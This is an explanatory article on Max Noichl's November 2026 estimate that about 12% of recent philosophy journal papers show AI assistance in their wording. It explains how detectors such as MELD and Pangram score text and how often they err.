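# How Much AI-Generated Text Is in Philosophy Journals: Max Noichl's November 2026 Estimate

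## The guest post and its setting

In November 2026 Max Noichl, a philosopher at Utrecht University, estimated that about 12% of the philosophy published that year involved some AI assistance. He used a detector, a program that scores how much a text resembles the output of a large language model (LLM) such as ChatGPT or Claude. His sample contained nearly 12,000 papers published from 2021 to 2026.

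Noichl posted the study on his own website on 16 November, under the title *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated* (2026). Two days later the philosophy news site Daily Nous ran a version of it as a guest post, *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), with an introduction by the site's editor, Justin Weinberg. The two versions describe the method in almost the same words. The caption of the main figure gives 11,954 papers in the first and 11,957 in the second, a difference far too small to affect the percentages. The headline result is worded more differently. Noichl used "AI-generated" in his title, while Weinberg wrote "some AI assistance" in his introduction, which also covers a paper whose author used an LLM only to polish the English. Weinberg's wording fits the study better, since Noichl was looking for any text that an AI model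 had generated or processed.

Daily Nous covers the philosophy profession, including its journals, jobs, prizes and disputes. It has run since March 2014 and is one of the field's most popular blogs. Weinberg teaches philosophy at the University of South Carolina.

Before he turned to AI text, Noichl had already collected philosophy papers in bulk and analyzed them with a program. According to the University of Bamberg's page *Maximilian Noichl*, he studied history and philosophy of science, along with psychology, in Vienna, and in 2019 he published a paper in the journal *Synthese* on the structure of recent philosophy. By 2024 he was working on a doctorate in theoretical philosophy at Utrecht. For *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, an entry to an essay competition on automating philosophy, he downloaded the open-access papers on the philosophy of AI from PhilArchive, an online archive,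 and added articles from ten reputable journals. He used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to extract 6,059 philosophical positions from the 1,025 papers left after filtering.

Noichl writes that he began the 2026 study because the philosophy he read had for some months given him a "nagging feeling" of "a distinct AI smell", and he wanted to look into it with data. He concludes that philosophers have begun to use AI substantially in their papers, that AI-generated text fairly often gets into "decent journals", and that it increasingly clogs the archives where philosophers deposit their drafts. Weinberg took this to mean that AI writing is not yet normal in philosophy articles but is becoming more common. He passed on Noichl's warning that the 12% figure would change with a different detector or a different tolerance for false alarms.

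### How a philosophy paper reaches its readers

A philosopher who has finished a paper removes their name from it and uploads it to a journal's website. The submission form may require authors to declare any use of AI tools, for any purpose. One author who faced such a form told The Philosophers' Cocoon, in *How reviewers think about (journal-permitted and) declared AI usage* (2025), that they worried about how reviewers would react to an honest answer. An editor looks at the paper first and rejects many submissions without further review. The rest go to referees, usually two, who specialize in the paper's topic. In most cases the referees do not know who wrote the paper, and the author never learns who the referees were. Each referee writes a report recommending acceptance, rejection or revision, and the editor decides.

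A paper can take a year or more to go from submission to publication, and longer if another journal rejected it first. Articles published in 2026 therefore contain a good deal of writing from 2025 and some from 2024. If philosophers' use of LLMs is growing, a count of AI text in these articles understates their current use.

In an October 2026 policy, *The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* tells referees and editors never to share a submitted manuscript with AI, citing the author's confidentiality and anonymity (BJPS 2026). The rule names Pangram, a commercial detector that many people use to check published and submitted writing. People outside a journal can't see its submissions, so they can test only the papers it accepted. Noichl's figure for published philosophy therefore leaves open how much AI text editors receive and how much of it they stop.

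Referees who may not use a detector have to rely on their own judgment, and those judgments differ. Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) contains a letter from an associate professor who had agreed to referee for a good general journal. After about 20 minutes with the submission, the professor was "completely convinced" that AI tools had written most or all of it, but the editor was less confident. The professor rejected the paper and was left writing comments for an author who, in the professor's view, had not written it. Nothing in the letter shows which of the two was right, and anyone's impression that a text is AI-written, including Noichl's, is similarly unverified.

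Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) describes supplying "evidence about evidence" as a growing part of a journal's function. When an article appears in *Nous* or *Ethics*, readers know that several human experts judged it worth publishing, and busy readers can use that to decide what to read. Finding AI text in a journal is therefore different from finding it on the open web, because people whose job was to read it closely have accepted it.

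A preprint is a version of a paper that its author makes public before a journal publishes it, and a preprint archive is a website that stores such papers for anyone to read. Philosophy's two main archives are PhilSci-Archive, which serves the philosophy of science, and PhilArchive, which covers the whole discipline and belongs to PhilPapers, a large online index of philosophical writing. On PhilSci-Archive, an author creates an account and uploads the paper without needing a referee's approval. The author can later replace it with a new version or add a link to the journal article. The results can be untidy. In a footnote to his earlier essay, Noichl remarked that PhilPapers had somehow taken in many machine-learning articles "as well as a large collection of random things".

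A high share of AI text in an archive would thus be weak evidence about journals, because no one at the archive can reject a paper on its merits. But the archives also hold many papers that journals accepted, since authors may deposit the accepted text as well as the draft. Most philosophy journals charge for access, so the free archives are attractive to anyone who needs thousands of full texts.

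### What a detector does, and how it errs

An LLM is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. By doing this repeatedly, it produces whole paragraphs in reply to a request. LLMs first came into wide public use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They tend to use certain words, rhythms and constructions more often than people do. A detector is another program, trained on examples of both LLM and human prose to distinguish between them.

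AI-text detectors long had a poor reputation. In June 2024, several associate editors of the journal *Dialectica* asked in Daily Nous' *AI Generated Content and Academic Journals* (2024) how other journals handled suspected AI-generated submissions. They worried that detectors were unreliable and that checking a manuscript might let it be used to train AI. Noichl agrees that detection was "extremely bad and unreliable" about three years before he wrote, and thinks it became reliable only in the last year or so, with products such as Pangram. He used a different detector, the openly available MELD.

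Most of the argument over a figure like 12% depends on four terms, which a small example can define. Suppose someone has 100 texts by people and 100 by an LLM, knows which is which, and runs a detector on all 200. The detector gives each text a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means the text more closely resembles LLM output. The user then picks a threshold, say 0.8, and every text that scores above it is flagged, meaning it is treated as AI text.

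Suppose the detector flags 2 of the 100 human texts and 90 of the 100 AI texts. Its false positive rate, the share of human texts it flags, is 2%, and its true positive rate, the share of AI texts it flags, is 90%. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. At 0.9 the detector might flag no human texts but only 70 of the AI texts, and at 0.5 it might flag 10 of the human texts and 98 of the AI texts. Detectors can differ in quality, but with any one detector, a user can reduce false positives only by missing more AI texts.

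Prevalence is the true share of AI texts in the pile. Here it is 50%, while the detector flags 92 of the 200 texts, or 46%. A survey can observe only the flagged share, and the gap between the two depends on the prevalence. If the pile had 100 human texts and only 10 AI texts, the detector would, at the same rates, flag 2 of the human texts and 9 of the AI texts. The flagged share would be 11 out of 110, or 10%, which is close to the prevalence of about 9%, although 2 of the 11 flagged texts would be human-written. With no AI texts in the pile, the detector would still flag 2 of the 100 human texts.

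When AI text is rare, false alarms can make up much of what a detector flags, so a small flagged share needs to be interpreted more carefully than a large one. An overall percentage can still be roughly right even if some of the individual verdicts are wrong. Noichl relies on this, since he says he wants a general sense of the discipline and is not judging any author's work for "potentially life-changing decisions". He worries as much about missed AI text as about false alarms. An editor deciding on a single manuscript would have to weigh those errors differently.

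### Why the question was live by autumn 2026

Daily Nous ran its first post on LLMs in July 2020. Six years later, on 26 October 2026, Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, could list AI-written articles, AI-written referee reports and floods of AI-generated submissions as things that had already happened. Some of the events of the preceding year, with the dates on which they were announced or reported:

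- 3 December 2025: the journal *Ethics* announced an AI policy, which asks authors to disclose AI-generated text, as Daily Nous reported in *Ethics Announces AI Policy*.
- 29 April 2026: Daily Nous, in *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals*, took up referee reports that looked AI-written.
- 20 July 2026: Daily Nous, in *A Scene from the AI Flooding of Academic Journals*, quoted Udo Schuklenk, an editor of *Bioethics*, on a double-digit number of apparently machine-generated submissions.
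- 13 August 2026: Simon Goldstein, in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, explained how Claude had written most of an article that *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published.
- Later in August 2026: the same journal decided to prohibit AI-authored content, according to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*.
- 1 September 2026: two philosophers in Singapore opened a competition for "primarily AI-generated" essays, which Daily Nous announced in *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest*.
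- 8 September 2026: the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) relayed a count of AI text in law reviews by Julian Nyarko, who had used Pangram.
- 7 October 2026: BJPS published its rules for authors, referees and editors.
- 15 October 2026: Weinberg (2026), in *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations*, reported that a growing number of US doctoral dissertations contain AI-generated text.

In his post of 26 October, Weinberg also reported that the Marc Sanders Foundation, which supports philosophy, would bring journal editors, academic presses and scholars together at New York University on 3 and 4 April 2027 to discuss a common response. The editors had many incidents to discuss but very little idea of the scale of the problem. AI-written work was reaching journals, according to a summary on Daily Nous, "but it isn't clear how much".

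Estimating how much AI-generated text is in philosophy journals takes five decisions, and each one limits the next. The first is whether to count only papers that an LLM wrote outright or every paper that shows traces of one. This determines which detectors are suitable, since a detector may be good at spotting raw LLM output but much worse at telling it from a human draft that an LLM has polished. The second is which detector to use, and its price and its length and language requirements restrict the third, which papers to collect and test. The fourth is where to set the detection threshold. This depends on the papers, because a threshold that is safe for one kind of prose may raise too many false alarms on another. The surest check is to try it on papers from the same source that are old enough to be free of AI text. The fifth is how to get from the flagged papers to a figure for philosophy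 as a whole, which has to allow for the detector's errors at that threshold and for all the journals that nobody sampled.

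## What counts as AI-generated text

Philosophers can use an LLM in many ways when writing a paper, and anyone who counts AI-generated text has to decide which of them to include. The lightest use is spelling correction, which changes a few words and commas in a finished paragraph. Polishing smooths the sentences but keeps their content and order. Paraphrasing puts the same claims into new words and sentence structures. When an LLM translates a paper from German, it picks every English word, but the argument comes from the author. An LLM can also expand a page of notes into several pages of prose, adding some new content. In full generation, the LLM writes the paper from little more than a topic or a thesis.

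Other uses of LLMs contribute none of a paper's wording. An author may ask Claude for objections to an argument, or for literature on a topic, and then write the paper unaided. A detector analyzes only the finished text, so it can't identify this kind of help, even if the paper's best idea came from the LLM. Yet it may flag a paper translated by an LLM even if the author worked out every argument alone. A detector-based count therefore measures LLM wording and is a poor guide to how much of the thinking an LLM did.

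### How strong a trace each use leaves

Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, measured the traces of different kinds of editing. They took about 1,000 human-written English texts, had three LLMs edit them under 31 different instructions, and ran the results, more than 270,000 texts, through EditLens, a detector built to measure AI editing. EditLens gives each text a score from 0 to 1. Shan and colleagues divided that scale into a human zone, an edited zone and a generated zone, and the edited texts fell into them as follows:

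| What the LLM had to do | Human zone | Edited zone | Generated zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct spelling and grammar | 41.7% | 57.3% | 1.1% |
| Paraphrase | 4.7% | 75.2% | 20.1% |
| Improve the flow | 4.3% | 71.6% | 24.1% |
| Add detail | 3.9% | 65.0% | 31.1% |
| Make the text clearer or more persuasive | 2.9% | 59.6% | 37.5% |

Of these edits, only spelling and grammar correction often passed for untouched human writing. Edits that an author would call polishing can leave as strong a trace as expansion. More than a third of the texts that an LLM had made "clearer" fell in the generated zone.

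When the LLM had changed at most a fifth of the words, 58% of the texts stayed in the human zone, compared with fewer than 5% when it had changed between 40% and 60%. A spelling check on a professional philosopher's draft would change far less than a fifth of the words, so it probably has almost no effect on how the draft is classified. The experiment used texts such as Wikipedia articles, Reddit answers and abstracts, so the exact percentages may not apply to philosophy papers.

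A single score also combines two quantities that *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates separately. The scope (Q) is the share of words that an LLM affected, and the intensity (M) is the average size of the change in those words. Their product, S = Q × M, is the overall magnitude of the editing. If an LLM lightly alters 80% of the words in a paper, with an intensity of 0.25, S is 0.2. S is also 0.2 if the LLM replaces 20% of the words outright, with an intensity of 1, though most people would call the first paper polished and the second partly AI-written. When Bao and colleagues tested nine commands from the writing assistant Grammarly, correcting mistakes barely changed the scope or the intensity. Adding detail increased the scope most, while paraphrasing mainly increased the intensity.

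They also tested the effect of human editing. In a set of 86 essays, the average score was 0.011 both before and after people revised their own drafts, compared with 0.594 for versions edited by an LLM. So ordinary redrafting doesn't raise the score as AI editing does. But human revision can lower the score of AI-generated text. In one collection of AI-generated texts reworked by professional writers, the score fell in 97% of cases. A philosopher who generates a draft and then rewrites it thoroughly may therefore get a lower score than one who writes every sentence and has an LLM smooth them.

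LLM editing and generation leave different stylistic traces, not just weaker or stronger ones. Shan and colleagues found that generated text has a more varied vocabulary than human text and spreads its words more evenly. Editing raised the variety only a little and made the spread slightly less even. Edited texts stood out instead for certain connecting words. "Notably" appeared 27 times as often as in human writing, and "consequently" about 21 times as often. Shan and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, based on 14 measures of style, to tell generated from human text. Even when an LLM had changed 60–80% of the words in a human text, the classifier labeled only 32% of the results as AI. A detector trained only on generated and human text can therefore miss a lot of editing.

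MELD, the detector that Noichl used, was trained on both AI-written text and human text rewritten by AI. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *MELD*, had four LLMs rewrite passages from scientific papers, or write new ones, under nine instructions. Light copy-edits make up about 42% of the resulting AI passages, and a copy-edited passage could keep up to 90% of the original's five-word sequences. MELD therefore learned to treat even a fairly lightly polished paragraph as AI text. Li and colleagues excluded passages that the LLMs returned almost word for word, to avoid labeling what was in effect human prose as AI text. This removed 22.6% of the output from one of the four LLMs.

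Translation is the least tested of these uses. One of the nine instructions was to rewrite an English passage as though someone had translated it into another language and back, which only imitates translation. None of the 31 instructions that Shan and colleagues used was to translate a text. Translation seems likely to leave a strong trace, since the LLM produces all of the paper's English wording, but neither team measured this.

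### Three descriptions of one result

Noichl's site and Daily Nous describe the result in three ways. The title on Noichl's site uses "might be AI-generated". Daily Nous uses the broader phrase "some AI assistance", which strictly includes an author who only asked Claude for objections. No detector can count that author. In the description of the main figure on Noichl's site, "the share of text scoring above the threshold" rises to around 12% in 2026. This wording refers to detector scores and does not specify how the text was produced.

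Noichl's rule counts text that went through an AI model "in *any form*", so paraphrased, translated and polished papers all count if the LLM left enough of a trace. "AI-generated" may be much too narrow a label for these papers. When Li and colleagues ran MELD on scientific papers, it classified fewer than 2% of the flagged passages as generated from scratch. "Some AI assistance" is slightly too broad, and "AI assistance that shows in the wording" would be about right.

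Noichl counts broadly because, he writes, editing, translation and full generation remain hard to tell apart, especially in very short texts. Jabarian and Imas (2025) raise the same difficulty in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a comparison of detectors. They note that an institution may encourage grammar correction and forbid other uses of AI, yet be unable to distinguish them. A broad count avoids having to sort the uses, but it combines papers in which non-native speakers used AI to polish their English with papers that AI wrote entirely. Weinberg similarly warned that the figures for dissertations don't show how the students used AI and may include uses that nobody would object to.

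### Counting papers and counting words

The figure's description departs from the other two in its unit as well. One can count papers, and ask what share of them contain AI text, or count words, and ask what share of all the words came from an LLM. If the papers are equally long, a simple equation connects the two:

share of words = share of papers with AI text × average AI share within those papers

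The share of words that are AI-generated is smaller than the share of papers that contain AI-generated text, unless all of those papers are AI-generated from beginning to end.

Julian Nyarko's count for leading law reviews, quoted in Leiter Reports' *How often is AI being used to write (some or all of)* (2026), illustrates how large the gap can be. Pangram identified some AI-written text in 25 of 165 articles published in 2026 (15.2%). Nine articles (5.5%) had more than 5% AI words, and only one was mostly AI text, at 64.6%. AI text made up 1.10% of all the words the reviews published, so by the equation above, the average affected article was only about 7% AI text. In four of the 25, Pangram found AI text only in the abstract or summary.

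Even the growth rate depends on the unit, so the choice of unit can make the increase look more or less alarming. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of law review articles with any AI text rose 4.6-fold, from 3.3%. The share with more than 5% AI words roughly tripled, and the share of words rose 5.5-fold, from 0.20%.

For philosophy, the equation gives two quite different results. Suppose that, on average, half of each affected paper is AI text. If 12% is the share of papers, then 6% of the words came from an LLM. If 12% is the share of words, which is the literal reading of the description of Noichl's figure, then 24% of the papers contain AI text. The description may just be using "text" loosely to mean papers. The 12% is comparable with another study's percentage only if both refer to the same unit. Nanyang Technological University's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by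 AI?* (2026) reports a very similar number for biomedicine, 12.4% of the 2025 papers that Richard She analyzed. That figure includes every paper with at least one passage that Pangram classified as AI-written, and a single paragraph can be enough.

### Five papers under four rules

Suppose a journal publishes five papers of 8,000 words each. The first paper's author never used an LLM. The second paper's author had an LLM check the spelling, and it changed 40 words. The third paper's author wrote in German and had an LLM translate the whole paper. The fourth paper's author wrote everything except one 1,200-word section, which an LLM generated. An LLM generated the entire fifth paper.

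There are four ways to count the papers. The most inclusive counts any paper in which an LLM left a trace. The second counts papers with more than 2% AI text, which is roughly the cutoff in the dissertation figures. In an 8,000-word paper, 2% is 160 words, so an LLM-written abstract of 200 words would put it over the cutoff. The third counts papers in which an LLM generated more than half of the text, and the fourth counts only papers that an LLM generated entirely.

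| Paper | Words from an LLM | Any trace | More than 2% | More than half | Wholly generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0 | no | no | no | no |
| Spell-checked | 40 | yes | no | no | no |
| Translated from German | 8,000 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| One generated section | 1,200 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Wholly generated | 8,000 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Share of papers** | | **80%** | **60%** | **40%** | **20%** |

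Depending on the rule, 80% or 20% of the same five papers count as AI-generated. Measured by word count, the share is 43%, or 17,240 of the 40,000 words. The translated paper contains 8,000 of those 17,240 words. If a translation counts as the author's own text, the AI-generated share falls to 9,240 words, or 23%.

Using a detector instead of full knowledge changes the results again. A detector is very unlikely to detect forty corrected words in 8,000, so a search for any trace of AI text would probably find three papers, the same number as under the 2% rule. A detector that averages its scores over the whole paper could also miss the generated section of 1,200 words, while one that scores each passage separately is much more likely to find it.

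Noichl's rule covers four of the five papers in principle and perhaps three in practice. The term "AI-generated" in his title properly describes one of them, or two if a single generated section is enough. The translated paper is the hardest case because all of its English came from an LLM, so a detector may score it much like the wholly generated paper. An editor would have to ask the author for the German draft to tell the two apart with any confidence.

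## How the detector works and how often it errs

MELD scores a text by its wording alone. A neural network turns each piece of the text into numbers that capture its style, and MELD measures whether these numbers are closer to those for human writing or to those for the output of known LLMs. It doesn't use a list of suspicious words. Li and colleagues have published two versions of MELD, one in May 2026 and a heavily reworked one in September, which is the version Noichl describes.

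### From words to a score

MELD first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. A 400-word page comes to roughly 500 tokens. A neural network called an encoder then converts each token into a list of 1,792 numbers. MELD's encoder, Ettin-1B, has about a billion adjustable parameters. It uses the words on both sides of a token, so "good" gets different numbers in "a good argument" and "the good life". A second, tiny network reduces the 1,792 numbers to 48. These are the token's coordinates in what Li and colleagues call a style space, where tokens from similarly written passages should lie close together.

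The space also contains fifteen reference points. Eight are human anchors, which represent different ways people write. The other seven are centers for families of LLMs: OpenAI's GPT models, Claude, Gemini and its open relative Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Qwen, and a mixed group for all other models. Human writing needs several anchors because it varies so much. When Li and colleagues replaced the eight anchors in the finished detector with a single one, every text in a large collection of human writing scored above zero, up from 0.8% with all eight.

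For each token, MELD calculates seven margins, one per family. A margin expresses how much closer the token lies to that family's center than to the nearest human anchor:

margin = τ × (squared distance to nearest human anchor − squared distance to family center) + b

Here τ is a scaling factor and b is a constant for each family, and MELD learns both in training. It cuts off margins below −30 or above 30, which limits the influence of any single token. It then combines the seven margins into one token score:

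token score = ln(e^margin₁ + e^margin₂ + … + e^margin₇)

The result is always slightly higher than the largest margin, so a token scores high if it resembles the output of any one family. Resembling several families raises the score only a little more. The three tokens below are invented examples, with τ = 1 and b = 0.

| Token | Squared distance to nearest human anchor | To Claude center | To GPT center | To each other center | Token score |
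|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 5.3 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1.9 |
| C | 3 | 10 | 11 | 16 | −6.7 |

Token A has a margin of 9 − 4 = 5 for Claude and 9 − 5 = 4 for GPT. Its other five margins are −7 and add almost nothing to its score, which is ln(e⁵ + e⁴ + 5e⁻⁷), or about 5.3. Token B is equally far from every point, so all its margins are zero and its score is the neutral value, ln 7, or about 1.9. Token C is close to a human anchor and gets a clearly negative score.

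MELD scores a document by averaging the highest quarter of its token scores. Suppose a text consists of these three tokens and five more that score −0.5, −2.1, −3.0, −4.4 and −5.2. The highest quarter is the top two scores, 5.3 and 1.9, so the document score is their average, 3.6. The average of all eight would be −1.8.

Half of the human texts in Li and colleagues' collection scored below −5.5. Only 0.8% scored above zero, so a threshold that flags 1% of them is just below zero. The score can be converted to a number between 0 and 1, but Li and colleagues warn against reading that number as the probability that an LLM wrote the text.

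### A paper with one AI-written section

Averaging only the top quarter of token scores helps MELD find AI text in a mostly human paper. If an LLM wrote one 1,200-word section of an 8,000-word paper, as in the earlier example, that section contains 15% of the tokens and can fill three-fifths of the top quarter. If its tokens score 5 on average, and the author's most AI-like tokens, which fill the rest, score −4, the paper's score is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−4) = 1.4. With a threshold near zero, MELD would flag the paper even though its author wrote 85% of it.

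A 200-word AI-generated abstract would probably escape detection. It contains 2.5% of the paper's tokens, or a tenth of the top quarter, so if the rest of that quarter averages −5, the score is about −4. Once AI text makes up more than a quarter of a paper, more of it can barely raise the score. A very high score therefore can't show whether an LLM wrote a third of the paper or all of it.

Li and colleagues tested this design on documents containing 10% AI text. They measured the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, where 50% means guesswork. Averaging all the tokens instead of using the top-quarter rule lowered the AUROC by 1.3 percentage points, so the rule helps modestly.

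They also prove a limit on how much a few altered token scores can change the result. Forty corrected words are about 50 tokens, and the top quarter of a 10,000-token paper is 2,500 tokens. Each token score can change by at most 60, so the paper's score can change by at most 50 × 60 / 2,500 = 1.2. The limit is only approximate for a spelling check, because changing a word also slightly alters the numbers the encoder gives its neighbors. Even so, a spell-checked paper with a typical human score would stay far below the threshold.

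Li and colleagues tested MELD on windows of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, so an 8,000-word paper fills about five windows. Someone repeating the study could pool the tokens of the entire paper, or score each window separately and use the highest score. The second method would be more likely to catch a single generated section, but it would also give every human-written paper of that length about five chances to be flagged by mistake. With either method, the threshold has to come from old papers scored in the same way.

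### What MELD learned from

During training, a program adjusts the encoder, the anchors and the centers whenever they give a wrong result for a text of known origin. The September version was trained on about 10.3 million texts, 3.3 million of them written by people. They included web pages from before 2020, essays, peer reviews and scientific papers.

The most useful part for scholarly prose is the rewritten scientific passages, about 1.25 million of which Li and colleagues paired with their originals. The originals are around 600 words long and come from arXiv, a preprint archive used mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science. Li and colleagues chose only papers whose versions all dated from before 2021, and they kept the equations and citations unchanged. Each pair shares a topic, a line of reasoning and most technical terms, so MELD has to learn to tell the two passages apart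 by their phrasing.

The pairing itself improved MELD. On texts held back from training, the full version caught 98.3% of AI texts at a 1% false positive rate. When Li and colleagues removed one half of each pair, the detection rate fell to 94.6%. Removing the same amount of material as complete pairs lowered it only to 96.7%.

Line breaks alone identified the AI half in 93% of pairs, because the human passages kept the line breaks of their source files while the LLMs usually returned continuous text. To weaken this misleading clue, Li and colleagues added and removed line breaks at random, which cut the figure to 56%, barely better than guessing. In a test on 186 documents, the finished detector had a false positive rate of 1.6% under the worst formatting, compared with 8.6% for a version trained without a step that keeps scores stable across formats. Text extracted from journal PDFs is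 full of broken lines and split words, so anyone repeating Noichl's study should clean the old and new papers in the same way.

The training data represent the LLM families very unevenly, with 2.6 million texts from GPT models but only about 66,000 from Claude. MELD still separated Claude's texts from human ones as well as it did those of the other families. Noichl suspects that MELD is weaker than Pangram on the newest LLMs. This would matter less for journal articles, which are published long after they are written, than for the archives, where a draft can appear the day its author finishes it.

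### How MELD did in its developers' tests

The figure that Noichl quotes comes from a test with four LLMs whose texts were not in MELD's training data: Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Li and colleagues collected 7,862 human texts in eight genres, including news, recipes, poems and scientific abstracts, and had each LLM write a counterpart to every one. At a 1% false positive rate, MELD flagged 99.7% of the AI texts.

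This excellent result is a poor guide to how much AI text MELD catches in philosophy. The LLMs wrote these texts outright, at target lengths of 180 to 500 words, while Noichl was also looking for papers that an LLM had only polished or translated. The test also included no full-length academic papers. Li and colleagues set the threshold on the human texts in the test, so the 1% covers recipes and poems as well as scholarly prose. Noichl avoided this last problem by setting his own threshold on philosophy papers from 2021 and 2022.

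Another test was closer to Noichl's purpose. Li and colleagues had two DeepSeek models rewrite scientific passages under the same nine instructions as before, including light polishing. The training data contained no text from DeepSeek's LLMs, but MELD still caught about 98% of the rewrites. It attributed most of them to GPT or Qwen, so it apparently detects an unfamiliar LLM by its resemblance to familiar ones. Users can add a center for a new family from 64 sample texts without retraining the detector.

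MELD did much worse on Beemo, a collection of LLM texts that expert editors had reworked. Its AUROC there was about 82%, which means that when a human text was compared with an AI text, the human text scored higher almost one time in five. Three other detectors had AUROCs of 51% to 69%. Li and colleagues suggest that the labels may partly explain the low results, because some lightly edited AI text can count as human in this test. The result still fits Bao and colleagues' finding that human revision lowers the score of AI-generated text.

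### Two versions and a mirror

The differences between the two versions are large enough to affect a study like Noichl's.

| | May 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Ettin-400M | Ettin-1B |
| Training texts | 6.6 million | 10.3 million |
| Pairs of scientific passages and rewrites | none | about 1.25 million |
| How it combines tokens | averages all of them | averages the top quarter |
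| AI texts caught from the four recent LLMs, at 1% false positives | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The May version averages the encoder's output over all the tokens in a window and converts the average directly into a score between 0 and 1, without human anchors or family centers. For longer documents, it averages the scores of overlapping windows. If one window in five were AI text with a score near 1 and the others scored near 0, the paper would get only about 0.2, so this version would be much more likely than its successor to miss a single generated section. On the model's page, Li and colleagues call it a research tool, "not a forensic tool", and tell users to set the threshold using texts like their own.

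Running MELD requires its weights, the numbers that training produced. Noichl couldn't get the official weights and used a mirror, a copy someone else had uploaded to the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Anyone repeating the study should check that the mirror contains the September version. File size is a quick test because the May weights take up about 1.6 gigabytes, while a model with a billion parameters would need around 4 at the same precision. A mix-up would have a limited effect on the estimate. With the threshold set on old philosophy papers, either version would flag about 1% of those papers, but the May version might miss more AI text in the new ones.

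### Why Noichl chose MELD over Pangram

Noichl thinks Pangram is probably the better detector, but he gives three reasons for using MELD. The first is cost. He puts Pangram's price at around $5 per paper, which would come to about $60,000 for the nearly 12,000 published papers in his study, while MELD needs only a rented or borrowed graphics processor. The $5 looks high next to the average of 2.3 cents per passage that Jabarian and Imas recorded in 2025. At that rate, an 8,000-word paper would have cost well under a dollar. Prices may have changed, but cost may be a weaker reason than it seems.

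Noichl also had reasons besides price for using MELD. Because it is open, he could inspect how it works and what it was trained on, and measure its errors on his own collection. Pangram's makers can update it without notice, so a study that used it might be impossible to repeat exactly. MELD also let him keep papers that may be under copyright on machines he controlled, which would matter even more to an editor with a confidential submission.

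There is little evidence on how much accuracy he gave up. In May, Li and colleagues compared MELD with commercial detectors on RAID, a large public test that includes texts altered to confuse detectors. At a 1% false positive rate, MELD caught 99.2% of the AI texts, Grammarly's detector caught 98.2%, and GPTZero caught 92.9%. The comparison did not include Pangram.

### Independent tests of commercial detectors

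In July 2026, Daily Nous advised referees against using detectors, partly because the tools seemed "of questionable accuracy". Noichl views detectors more favorably and cites Jabarian and Imas. Their test supports his view for text written entirely by an LLM, but it included no academic prose.

Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, from news, blogs, product reviews, restaurant reviews, résumés and novels. Four LLMs, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, each wrote a matching passage for each. With thresholds of 0.5 or higher, Pangram flagged none of the human passages. Two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and Originality.ai, flagged 0.7% and 0.1% of them. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on the LLM. GPTZero missed 0.3% to 2.9%, and Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4.

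The gap widened when Jabarian and Imas used a program that rewrites AI text to disguise it. GPTZero then missed about half or more of the passages in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. RoBERTa, an older open detector, flagged at least 90% of the human passages as AI at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. That result probably explains some of free detectors' bad reputation, but it has little bearing on MELD, because RoBERTa was trained on the output of GPT-2, an LLM from 2019.

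Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial detectors on newer LLMs. Its human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words, all written before 2022 by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 297 passages in response to a short, plain request and another 297 imitating a particular author's style.

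| Detector | Human text flagged | Plain AI text missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 0.7% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% | 18% | 29% |

All three detectors caught nearly all the plain AI text, but each missed at least a tenth of the imitations overall and about a quarter of the scientific imitations. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages in which Gemini imitated an author. With so few passages, the true miss rate could be between a third and two-thirds. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss. Without this rule, Pangram's overall miss rate for imitations falls from 10% to 6%.

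Scientific prose is the closest of the three genres to a philosophy article, so this result is the most worrying one for any count of AI text in journals. Epoch AI didn't test MELD, but there's no obvious reason to expect it to do better. If many philosophers had LLMs imitate the philosophers' own style, a detector-based count would be too low.

Neither test is large enough to confirm the false positive rate that Pangram's makers report, which Noichl gives as one in 10,000. If a detector makes no mistakes on n human texts, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. That upper limit is 0.15% for Jabarian and Imas' 1,992 passages and 0.6% for Epoch AI's 495. Confirming a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 human texts with no errors.

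Stefan Sciaraffa, a philosopher at McMaster University, ran hundreds of student essays from 2022 and earlier through Pangram "without a single hit", according to Leiter Reports' *AI cheating and pangram redux* (2026). Richard She, in *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, used Pangram on articles from 13 major journals and found almost no AI text in those published from 2021 to 2024. The papers from 2021 and most of 2022 predate ChatGPT, so the low count for those years shows that Pangram rarely mistakes biomedical writing for AI text. The low count for 2023 and 2024 could mean either that few authors used LLMs or that Pangram missed the AI text.

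### Pangram's critics

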